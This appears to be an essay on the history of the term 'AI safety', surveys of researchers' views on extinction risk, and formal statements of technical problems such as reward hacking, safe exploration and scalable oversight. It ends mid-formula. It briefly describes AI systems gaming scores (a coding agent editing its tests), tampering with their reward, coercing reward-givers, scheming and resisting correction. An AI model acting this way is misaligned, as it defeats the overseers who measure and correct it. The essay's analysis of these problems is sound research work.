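Google's announcement had the same emphasis. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. Many AI researchers at the time were impatient with any other approach. In an interview for FLI, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Conn (2016) noted that researchers at the four White House AI symposia she had watched that summer often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. A paper about extinction would probably have lost that audience.

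People with no particular interest in superintelligence could use the agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the agenda's five problems to real cases and looked for aspects of those cases that the existing frameworks didn't adequately address. They could criticise the agenda using evidence of present harms because it defined the problems without reference to the distant future.

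### Was the broad meaning a strategy?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has long worked on existential risk, thinks the broadening was deliberate. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), he writes that people adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015, in what he views as an effort to "legitimize" work on existential risk by extending the name to matters like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example and considers the effort partly successful. According to Krueger, people popularised the phrase "AI existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety". Krueger later became a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Yarin Gal, who held the same post, described his own field as AI safety but did not apply the label "AI existential safety" to himself.

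The documents of 2015 and 2016 support his account of the broadening. People who feared extinction organised and funded a programme that also covered car makers' liability and household robots. The letter that launched it didn't mention that fear or use the name "AI safety".

His chronology is slightly off, because the name already referred to the existential-risk group when the broadening began. On 11 January 2015, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed. The three people it named as AI safety researchers were Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. It listed Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, among the scientists. So the organisers seem to have kept a name they were already using and invited other people to share it.

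The motive is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy described its grant as "field-building" and wanted academics to feel that applying was a good use of their time, which fits Krueger's account. But Amodei and Olah said they avoided extreme scenarios because experiments on existing systems would produce better research. They may well have believed this and also welcomed the respectability. *Concrete Problems* had several co-authors with ties to the other group. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt had signed the 2015 letter, and Christiano led one of the projects that FLI funded. Nobody was hiding the connection, though. Russell and colleagues discussed superintelligence over several pages, and *Concrete Problems* cites Bostrom's book.

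Krueger's earlier writing also suggests that the meaning of "AI safety" was not diluted very much. He quotes his 2021 doctoral thesis, which said that the term had until recently been the most common one for technical work on reducing existential risk from AI. If so, the narrow meaning survived for at least several years after *Concrete Problems*.

### Existential safety as a separate subject

In 2020 Critch and Krueger wrote a research agenda for existential safety, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. It opens by stating that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length, even though they were familiar with *Concrete Problems* and with MIRI's agenda on aligning superintelligence, which they list among the related work.

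They suggested several reasons for this silence. Computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the possible harms of their inventions, and the association with science fiction put some academics off. Most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller harms, and researchers tend to explain it in terms of the smaller harms because those are more concrete. The worry about science fiction fits Krueger's later account of a search for legitimacy, but researchers could prefer concrete examples without any strategic motive.

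Critch and Krueger organised their agenda around "prepotent" AI, which would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and which humanity could not stop once someone had deployed it. An AI system might be prepotent without matching human intelligence in general. They examined 29 areas of existing research, such as explaining a model's decisions, learning what people prefer and making systems that shut down reliably. For each area, they described how it might reduce the risk of extinction and how it might do harm.

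They saw existential safety as overlapping with both ordinary safety and ethics, not simply as the most severe part of ordinary safety. The AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity, they wrote, but some methods for making them safe might also work on much more powerful systems. Other methods might fail on powerful systems and leave people with a false sense of security. Some present-day problems usually classed as ethics, such as accountability, could become matters of survival if AI gained global influence. A researcher concerned about extinction could therefore have reason to work on accountability and to ignore a safety technique that only suits today's cars.

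Krueger now describes the new term as a defence against dilution, but in 2020 he and Critch called the overlap with smaller problems "a feature, not a bug" because it could lead to fruitful collaborations. They also said that leaving other safety and social issues out of the document was no judgement on their importance. Even so, the new term implied that readers could no longer tell from "AI safety" alone that the subject was extinction.

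Many people who wanted a more specific term than "AI safety" turned to "alignment". Krueger reports that "AI safety" has since come back into use as shorthand for work on existential risk, though it also covers much more. He recently met a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

### Institutions, money and the 2023 statement

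By then a network of organisations was teaching newcomers the narrow meaning. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies four of the network's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It describes a hypothetical computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology and joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*. The student encounters discussions of the future of humanity on the forums, then takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads the community's safety papers in the evenings. Someone who enters the field this way learns the term "AI safety" along with the fear of extinction.

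Ahmed and colleagues consider the field's foundational ideas to be longtermism, the study of existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Donors who held these ideas helped the field grow. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent heavily on effective altruist and longtermist projects before his exchange went bankrupt that year. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community, and may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

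This is good evidence about how one community works, but it can't show that all AI safety researchers belong to that community. Ahmed and colleagues chose which community to study by its ideas and then called it the "AI safety epistemic community". They say they do not explore parallel communities in depth. An engineer who writes safety cases for hospital software would fall outside the study whatever she called her work.

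The community's critics often called its work "AI safety" too, but kept the quotation marks. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems. The word "brand" implies that other kinds of AI safety are possible.

The most public link between the name "AI safety" and extinction came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories wanted governments and others around the world to make it a priority to reduce the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and they compared it with the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

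Hinton and Bengio had also signed the 2015 letter, which anyone who wanted reliable AI could support. Signing the new sentence meant accepting extinction as a serious risk, and LeCun did not sign it. The sentence doesn't contain the word "safety", but any report that named the publisher put "AI safety" and "extinction" together. The statement is strong evidence that leading researchers and executives were willing to treat extinction as a serious risk. It doesn't show whether other work on AI harms depends on that belief, since signing it didn't require a view on that question.

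The field's funding was changing at the same time. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of events and funding in the field, reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The early donors' reasons therefore explain less of the funding today.

### How old is the narrow meaning?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad definition, but they grant that the catastrophic conception "has been around as long as the phrase 'AI safety' itself". In support, they quote a statement from MIRI that an AI system with incomplete objectives will probably have incentives that "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want". The passage is undated and doesn't contain the phrase "AI safety", so it shows that an influential institute had this concern, but not who first used the phrase or what they meant by it.

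Engineers had put the words "AI" and "safety" close together. Fox titled a 2001 paper *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, and he meant the safety of patients. More often, engineers named the particular technology, as in "safe expert systems", or the industry, as in "nuclear safety". These titles show that people discussed the safety of AI in the broad sense well before 2015, but not that anyone used "AI safety" as the name of a field.

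The earliest uses as a name may come from people who belonged to both traditions. In a chapter published in 2013, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called for "artificial intelligence safety engineering" with superintelligence in mind. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list another 2013 paper, by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, among the works that connect AI safety to safety engineering. By January 2015 CSER could call Bostrom and his colleagues "AI safety researchers" without explaining the term. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are therefore probably right about the name of the field, although one engineering conference or journal that used the exact phrase in the 1990s would refute them. If they mean that people first cared about the safety of AI because they feared catastrophe, the work of Rushby and Fox shows otherwise.

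The claim that AI safety depends on existential risk by origin holds better for the field's institutions than for the problems it studies. Without the fear of extinction there would have been no MIRI and probably no FLI grants, and researchers might have taken much longer to study systems that resist correction. But engineers were concerned about side effects and unfamiliar inputs long before. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning something that different communities can work on together without agreeing on exactly what it is. People who want to reserve the name for existential risk can cite CSER's announcement of January 2015, while those who want to share it can cite *Concrete Problems*, which appeared a year and a half later and did more than any other document to make the name respectable.

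## What do AI safety researchers study, and do they believe in existential risk?

If AI safety is by definition about existential risk, most safety papers should concern that risk. If concern about the risk is what motivates the work, most people who want more safety research should take the risk seriously. Several teams have sorted thousands of papers and surveyed thousands of researchers, although most of the surveys cover AI researchers in general, not just safety researchers.

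### A review of 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic research, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained at least one term from each of three groups. The first group named the technology, with terms such as "artificial intelligence", "reinforcement learning" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The second covered any word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The third was meant to pick out a stage in a system's life, from design to deletion, but it included common words such as "model" and "data", so it probably excluded few papers.

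This search produced 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not include a clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation, or had results that applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. From the most common to the least, the types were:

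| Type of risk | What the papers study |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Models that fail on mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody can inspect; violations of privacy or ethical principles |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, or requirements that change faster than developers retrain the model |
| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from what people prefer |
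| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break safety constraints while they learn |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs designed to fool a model, and poisoned training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change over time |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that rewrite themselves, tamper with their own reward or resist correction |

Papers that discuss existential risk directly belong to the last and smallest type. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite three, which offer theoretical arguments about how a malevolent superintelligence might arise and how people might contain it. Other types include ideas that worry people who fear extinction. For example, they place mesa-optimisation under control enforcement. In mesa-optimisation, training produces a system that is itself an optimiser and may have a different objective from the one its developers chose.

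Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also used software to map which terms tend to occur together in titles and abstracts. They found four clusters, none of them about extinction. The largest is about people and society, with terms related to trust, accountability and health. The others are about the accuracy of classifiers, attacks on neural networks and defences against them, and keeping agents within constraints as they learn by trial and error.

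They see each cluster as continuing an older discipline. For example, work on constrained agents resembles control theory, and work on adversarial attacks resembles cybersecurity. The similarities are real, but they don't show that machine-learning researchers took these problems from engineers.

### How the search shaped the result

The word "robust" matters a lot here because statisticians used it long before anyone worried about AI. They call a method robust if a few bad data points don't ruin it. The cluster on classifiers includes support vector machines and random forests, which are older techniques for sorting data into categories. A researcher who makes a random forest less sensitive to mislabelled photographs may never have thought of the work as AI safety. The rule about motivation should have removed many such papers, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had to judge which motivations were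 clear enough. Noise and outliers were the largest of the eight types.

Other choices made existential risk less visible. The search closed on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. It left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people worried about superintelligence publish much of their work. It also left out most preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Citation tracing recovered some of them, and one of the 11 starting papers was a proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei to make AI systems safer by having them debate each other. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps and call their review a snapshot of peer-reviewed research.

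The share of AI safety research that concerns extinction depends on what counts as AI safety research, and people disagree about that. Someone who started with the Alignment Forum and added a few journals would probably find that the research is mostly about powerful future systems. That would be accurate for those sources, but a different selection could give a different result.

The review is stronger evidence for the more modest conclusion that a great deal of research on making AI safe goes on without any discussion of extinction. It found several hundred papers whose authors gave safety as a reason for their work, and most of those papers are about failures that don't threaten humanity. It is weaker evidence of how people use the name "AI safety", because papers didn't have to use that name to be included.

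### Safety and ethics researchers rarely write together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the papers that matched at least one of the 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords they had drawn up, then had a language model discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

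They then linked co-authors, excluding anyone with only one paper in the collection. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. They also traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and 88.1% of these chains passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people.

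Some of their other results make the divide look smaller. When they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" to authors at random, 86.4% of the chains still passed through the top 5%, so most of that concentration has little to do with the two fields. Just over half of the authors in the network matched keywords from both lists. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from safety than from within their own field.

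None of this measures what anyone believes about extinction. Roytburg and Miller describe the safety community as centred on highly capable AI, deceptive behaviour and existential risk, but their 114 keywords are much broader. They include "existential risk", but also "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safety training), "interpretability" and even "testing". A researcher who works only on jailbreaks would count as a safety researcher even if she thought extinction was impossible.

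The two groups may stay apart partly because they use different methods, which could limit collaboration even between researchers who agree about extinction risk. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value research with human subjects less, and they collaborated across disciplines less often.

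### Few conference papers study catastrophe directly

A more recent count uses a definition of safety much closer to existential risk. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro wrote *Whose Safety?* to find out whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and none of the 2,182 safety papers they identified names Black communities in its title or abstract. To count as safety, a paper had to be about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. They classified work on the robustness of narrow models separately, so much of the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review wouldn't have counted as safety.

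By this definition, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Three subjects account for 72% of the total. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has 761 papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 422, and training models to behave as intended has 398.

The 28 papers on catastrophic risk come from four small categories. Fourteen are about scheming and deception, and eleven test models for dangerous capabilities. Two are about control, meaning safeguards that should work even if a model tries to defeat them, and one is about biological weapons. Silva and Oduro were surprised that there were so few, given how prominent catastrophe is in the field's public arguments.

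Probably more than 28 of the papers bear on existential risk, because the model assigned each paper to only one category. Another 113 papers are on scalable oversight, and 37 are on agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed agents that MIRI helped to establish. If all of these count, the total rises to 178, or about 8%. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, preprints and company reports. The classification was least reliable in deciding whether safety was central to a paper. A second language model agreed with the first on 85% of papers, but much of that agreement could be due to chance.

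Even 8% is a small share, given that the definition names catastrophe, but the other papers aren't mainly about present harm to people either. Only 246 of the 2,182 abstracts mention any harm that AI does to people or social groups, not counting catastrophic risk or generic references to "harmful content". According to Silva and Oduro, 37% describe no harm at all. Much of this research is about properties of models, such as how a network represents a fact or how often an attack succeeds, and readers have to infer which disasters it might prevent.

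### Papers don't reveal their authors' fears

The researchers who wrote the 761 interpretability papers may want to understand AI and not think about extinction, or they may fear extinction and see interpretability as the best way to prevent it. An abstract that describes only how a network stores information is compatible with either motive.

A paper can reveal little about its authors' views on existential risk. *Concrete Problems* set aside extreme scenarios, but some of its authors took them very seriously. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander quotes a 2013 debate in which Amodei, one of those authors, discussed the dangers of superintelligence three years before the paper appeared. Christiano, another of its authors, later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at about 50%. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly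 lose control of AI in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Other safety researchers have given high estimates. Irving, who proposed the debate method with Christiano and Amodei, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives at least 10% and calls that "ridiculously high", quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Interpretability is the largest category in Silva and Oduro's count, so a survey of topics would not show Nanda's concern.

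But journalists quote these people because the numbers they give are alarming. Their cases show that some researchers who fear extinction write papers that don't mention it, but not how common such researchers are.

### What odds do AI researchers give?

The best-known surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and her colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high probabilities.

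Between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. In September 2026, Grace's team released a newer survey, based on answers from 2024. It covered 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, and Alexander says most of them were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, and Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher today.

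Survey results depend even more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The Harvard audience averaged 50.5% before the event began. The summit attendees are unlikely to represent everyone who works on AI safety, and an audience at a talk about AI and extinction is unlikely to represent the public.

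Some researchers object to the question. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do, or when this would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

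Van Erven's complaint casts more doubt on the precise figures than on the general finding that most researchers evidently don't dismiss the risk. Someone who has never thought about extinction may write 5% because zero seems too confident, so the answers are poor forecasts. But even a respondent who can't describe how extinction would happen may think the possibility deserves attention.

### Who wants more safety research?

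The newer survey offers a rough test of whether people support safety work only if they believe in existential risk. The best evidence would be a breakdown showing how many respondents with low risk estimates also wanted more safety research, but the two overall figures already limit what that number could be.

Let *p* be the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, and let *q* = 72% be the share who wanted safety research to have more priority. Suppose that everyone in the first group also wanted more safety research, which is the assumption most favourable to the claim about motive. Then the people who gave less than 10% but still wanted more research make up at least

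*q* − *p*

of all respondents. If "over half" means 51%, this is 21% of the sample. Only 49% gave less than 10%, so at least 21 out of every 49 of them, or about 43%, wanted more safety research. The true share could be anywhere between 43% and 100%. If *p* was really 60%, the minimum would be 12 out of every 40, or 30%.

The calculation assumes that the two percentages describe the same population, but AI Impacts doesn't ask everyone every version of a question. Of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, only 1,321 answered the extinction question quoted above. If the organisers assigned the questions at random, the result still holds approximately.

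Many AI researchers who put the risk below 10% want more safety research, which counts against the idea that only people who expect disaster support it. But someone who gives a 5% chance of human extinction might want more safety research because of that risk, since few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. A better test would look only at respondents who gave, say, 0.1% or less. If most of them also wanted more safety research, fear of extinction could hardly explain their support.

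A respondent can favour more safety research while working on something else, such as making models faster. Respondents may also have understood "AI safety" differently, some thinking of superintelligence and others of medical software, so the 72% may include people who want quite different research.

### Other reasons for concern

Few researchers name extinction as their main worry about AI when they can answer in their own words. A team at Responsible AI UK, a research programme, sorted thousands of researchers' written answers about AI into categories. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% were most worried about existential risk, which didn't reach the top ten concerns. The primary coder of the answers found researchers' concerns more varied, immediate and social than stories about extinction suggest.

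This is consistent with Grace's survey. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, because misinformation is already here. Asking for a probability makes people consider a danger they may rarely think about, while asking for their greatest worry leaves out all their other worries. Probability estimates are therefore better evidence of whether researchers reject the risk. The open answers better show what is on researchers' minds, which makes them better evidence about motive, since people are more likely to act on what already worries them.

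*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which surveyed AI practitioners and the public, also found inaccurate information among the most pressing concerns. Only 33% of the practitioners and 10% of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term effects.

Many experts also expect very large harms that fall short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after learning what the others think. The experts judged that, if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks they considered each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

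When the experts then assumed that society had taken pragmatic measures against each risk, the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe fell from 18 to 5. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. If these estimates are even roughly right, safety work could prevent enormous losses, which is a strong reason to fund it even without considering extinction. The experts might be too gloomy, since five years is a short time for so many disasters.

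Estimates are higher for less severe harms. In mid-2026, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a median 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, was 70%. Fifty deaths would be on the scale of a plane crash, and aviation authorities investigate those for reasons that don't depend on a belief in human extinction.

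These estimates weaken the claim about motive much more for work such as securing power stations against cyberattacks than for research on the mathematics of ideal agents.

### People who work on safety

Surveys of AI researchers in general don't show why safety researchers do their jobs. Bo and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they interviewed people who work on safety or ethics. Several said the field was moving away from theoretical and hypothetical problems and towards the effects of AI systems on their users. This suggests present harms are becoming a more common reason to enter the field. But people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested than most in research with human subjects, and the study was about methods rather than extinction. A researcher can also study how chatbots affect lonely people while fearing that later systems will escape human control.

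AI company employees have given several reasons for supporting the same measure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The statement warns that AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it. It doesn't mention extinction, though many signatories may also fear that. In a comment published with the statement, the computer scientist Dawn Song stressed that AI agents can already find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Laura Weidinger, who has studied the social harms of language models, wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. John Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government became involved.

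Support for slowing down extends beyond these companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Respondents could favour this because they fear extinction, mass unemployment or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show which of these motivates them.

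The clearest counterexamples would be people who work on safety but think existential risk is negligible. Krueger's acquaintance, who does "alignment" but dismissed "that crazy safety stuff", may be one. But a person can dislike a community without rejecting its predictions, and one conversation can't show how many others feel the same way. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible could easily do this work for commercial reasons.

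Given these surveys, the strong version of the claim about motive looks weak. People support safety work because they fear cyberattacks, misinformation and accidents, and many who want more of it think extinction is fairly unlikely. A weaker version is still plausible. Researchers who fear extinction may be especially willing to work on problems with no early commercial use, and the field might lose many of them if they became convinced humanity was safe. To find out, someone would have to ask safety researchers whether they would choose the same projects if the chance of extinction were zero.

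## Can the main technical problems be stated without mentioning extinction?

A researcher can work for years without thinking about extinction on a problem that makes sense only if powerful AI threatens humanity. To check whether a problem depends on that threat, we can state the problem and see what it assumes. Five problems are good test cases because both people who fear extinction and people who don't work on them: reward hacking, safe exploration, robustness to hostile or unusual inputs, scalable oversight, and corrigibility, which means not resisting correction or shutdown.

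### Reward hacking

Let *R* be the score that developers use to train or test a system, and let *U* measure what they really want from it. The system can hack the score if it has two possible ways of behaving, *a* and *b*, such that

*R*(*b*) > *R*(*a*) but *U*(*b*) < *U*(*a*).

Training on *R* then favours *b*, the worse behaviour. For a coding agent, *R* might be the number of tests its code passes, *U* the usefulness of the code, and *b* editing the tests.

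Economists know a version of this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Amodei and colleagues apply the law to their cleaning robot. The robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, so a designer rewards it for using bleach, and it pours the bleach down the drain. They also mention an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Online advertising had a similar problem. If a program shows popular adverts in larger type, they attract more clicks and become more popular still, so clicks no longer show which adverts are useful. People noticed all of these cases without any theory of superintelligence.

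Other work on reward hacking was more theoretical. An agent's reward has to be computed somewhere, such as in a sensor or a chip, and a capable enough agent might tamper with that mechanism, which researchers call wireheading. Amodei and colleagues were especially concerned about systems in which a person supplies the reward, because the agent would then have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Thinking about powerful future systems probably drew attention to wireheading, but the definition above covers it, since tampering raises *R* without raising *U*.

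### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't predict. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, warned that a self-driving car should not learn to drive by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. Amodei and colleagues call this problem, safe exploration, arguably the most studied of their five. Programmers can give a robot helicopter a fixed rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they can't write a rule for every way an agent might damage a power grid.

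Researchers often state the problem as a constrained decision problem. The designer looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, that will

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ *d*,

where E means the expected value, the cost is whatever the designer wants to limit, and *d* is the limit.

Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of two policies. Under policy A, it earns an average reward of 10 per trip and collides with something on 3% of trips. Under policy B, it earns 8 and collides on 0.5%. Each trip has a cost of 1 if the robot collides and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the collision rate. If the limit is 1%, A is not allowed, and the designer chooses B even though it earns less.

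She could instead drop the limit and subtract a penalty for each collision. A earns 2 more per trip than B but causes 0.025 more collisions, so she would choose B only if the penalty was above 2 ÷ 0.025 = 80. With a limit, she doesn't have to decide what a collision is worth, but the limit applies only to the average. If the robot used A on one trip in five and B on the rest, it would collide on exactly 1% of trips, which is within the limit, and earn an average of 8.4 per trip, which is more than B earns alone.

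The designer can estimate the collision rates by letting the robot drive in a simulator or under supervision. In 10,000 trips, B would collide about 50 times, which is enough to show that its rate is well below 1%.

If we replace "collision" with "irreversible loss of control" and keep the same numbers, the mathematics is unchanged and the designer still chooses B. But few people would accept a 1% chance of permanently losing control of AI, so *d* would have to be far smaller. The designer also can't estimate the rate by trial, because the first loss of control would end the experiment. She would need to rely on theory, simulations, or smaller failures that she thinks resemble the large one, and people disagree about how much such evidence would be enough.

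This difficulty also arises without existential risk. If a rover on Mars tips over, nobody can set it upright, so some researchers restrict exploration to states from which the agent can return. Nuclear engineers can't measure the rate of meltdowns by causing them. They can learn from a meltdown when one happens, but nobody could use the lessons of an extinction. Existential risk can therefore change what counts as harm, how low the limit on it should be and how anyone could check that limit, but robot designers already had the same problem.

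### Hostile and unusual inputs

Developers train a model on one distribution of inputs and then use it on another. Amodei and colleagues want the model to often perform well on the new distribution and to recognise when it is performing badly. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make highly confident mistakes on noisy ones. In their office example, a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet tries to wash one with soap.

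Statisticians have a partial solution for cases where only the mix of inputs changes and the right answer for each input stays the same. Developers can give each training example *x* a weight of

*p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*).

If night scenes make up 10% of the training photographs but will make up half of the photographs in use, each night photograph in the training set gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each daytime one gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The method becomes unreliable when the two distributions differ greatly. Developers also can't test the assumption behind it without correct answers for the new inputs, so the model may fail without anyone noticing. Econometricians have developed other methods that make weaker assumptions.

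Hostile inputs need a stricter standard because an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose the attacker may add any change *δ* to an input, provided its size is at most *ε*. Developers then look for the model *h* that minimises the average, over the training examples, of

max *L*(*h*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), taken over all changes *δ* of size at most *ε*,

where *L* is the loss when the correct answer is *y*. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list work on this kind of optimisation among the most cited contributions in their review. Its purpose is familiar from computer security. People who run spam filters have long had to deal with senders who reword their messages to get through.

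Neither formula includes the size of the disaster. Of the five problems, robustness depends least on existential risk. Someone worried about extinction may value it because a safety check that relies on a trained model can fail silently. A power company has the same reason to value it, since an agent might wrongly conclude that a region is short of electricity and overload the grid.

### Scalable oversight and learning from human feedback

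Suppose the best test of a cleaning robot is how happy its owner would be after inspecting the office for several hours. That inspection takes too long to repeat after every training run. In one version of the problem, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of runs, but its developers judge it by the reward from all of them. It has to find signals that are easier to get, such as the owner's answer to "Is the room clean?", and learn when they are reliable. Hiding dirt under a rug would make the owner's answer a less reliable sign of the real reward, so an agent that depends on such answers might avoid doing it.

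The main practical response so far has been to train a model that predicts people's judgements. This began as a way to make robots and other agents easier to teach. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) proposed a system that would let people teach an agent quickly and with little effort. A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent uses these signals to learn a function *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts how much the trainer would approve of action *a* in situation *s*. It can then choose the action with the highest predicted approval.

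In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone gave two practical reasons for this design. Mistakes are harmful in areas such as driving and investment, so agents should learn from fewer trials. People who know a task well often can't program, but they can tell whether an agent is doing it properly. In tests on two tasks, people without technical training taught agents to perform well, and the agents needed fewer attempts than agents that learned alone.

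Researchers in Europe used comparisons instead of approval signals. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot demonstrate a behaviour, which an expert ranked against earlier ones. The robot used the rankings to estimate how good other behaviours would be, and then demonstrated a new one. They wanted to train robots without relying on simulators. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011) also combined preferences with reinforcement learning. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) gave the example of robot swarms. An expert can hardly write a reward function for a swarm or demonstrate what each robot should do, but can often say which of two attempts was better.

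Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought these ideas to much harder tasks. A person watches two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network *r̂* learns to assign rewards that explain these choices. If *r̂*₁ and *r̂*₂ are its total predicted rewards for the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

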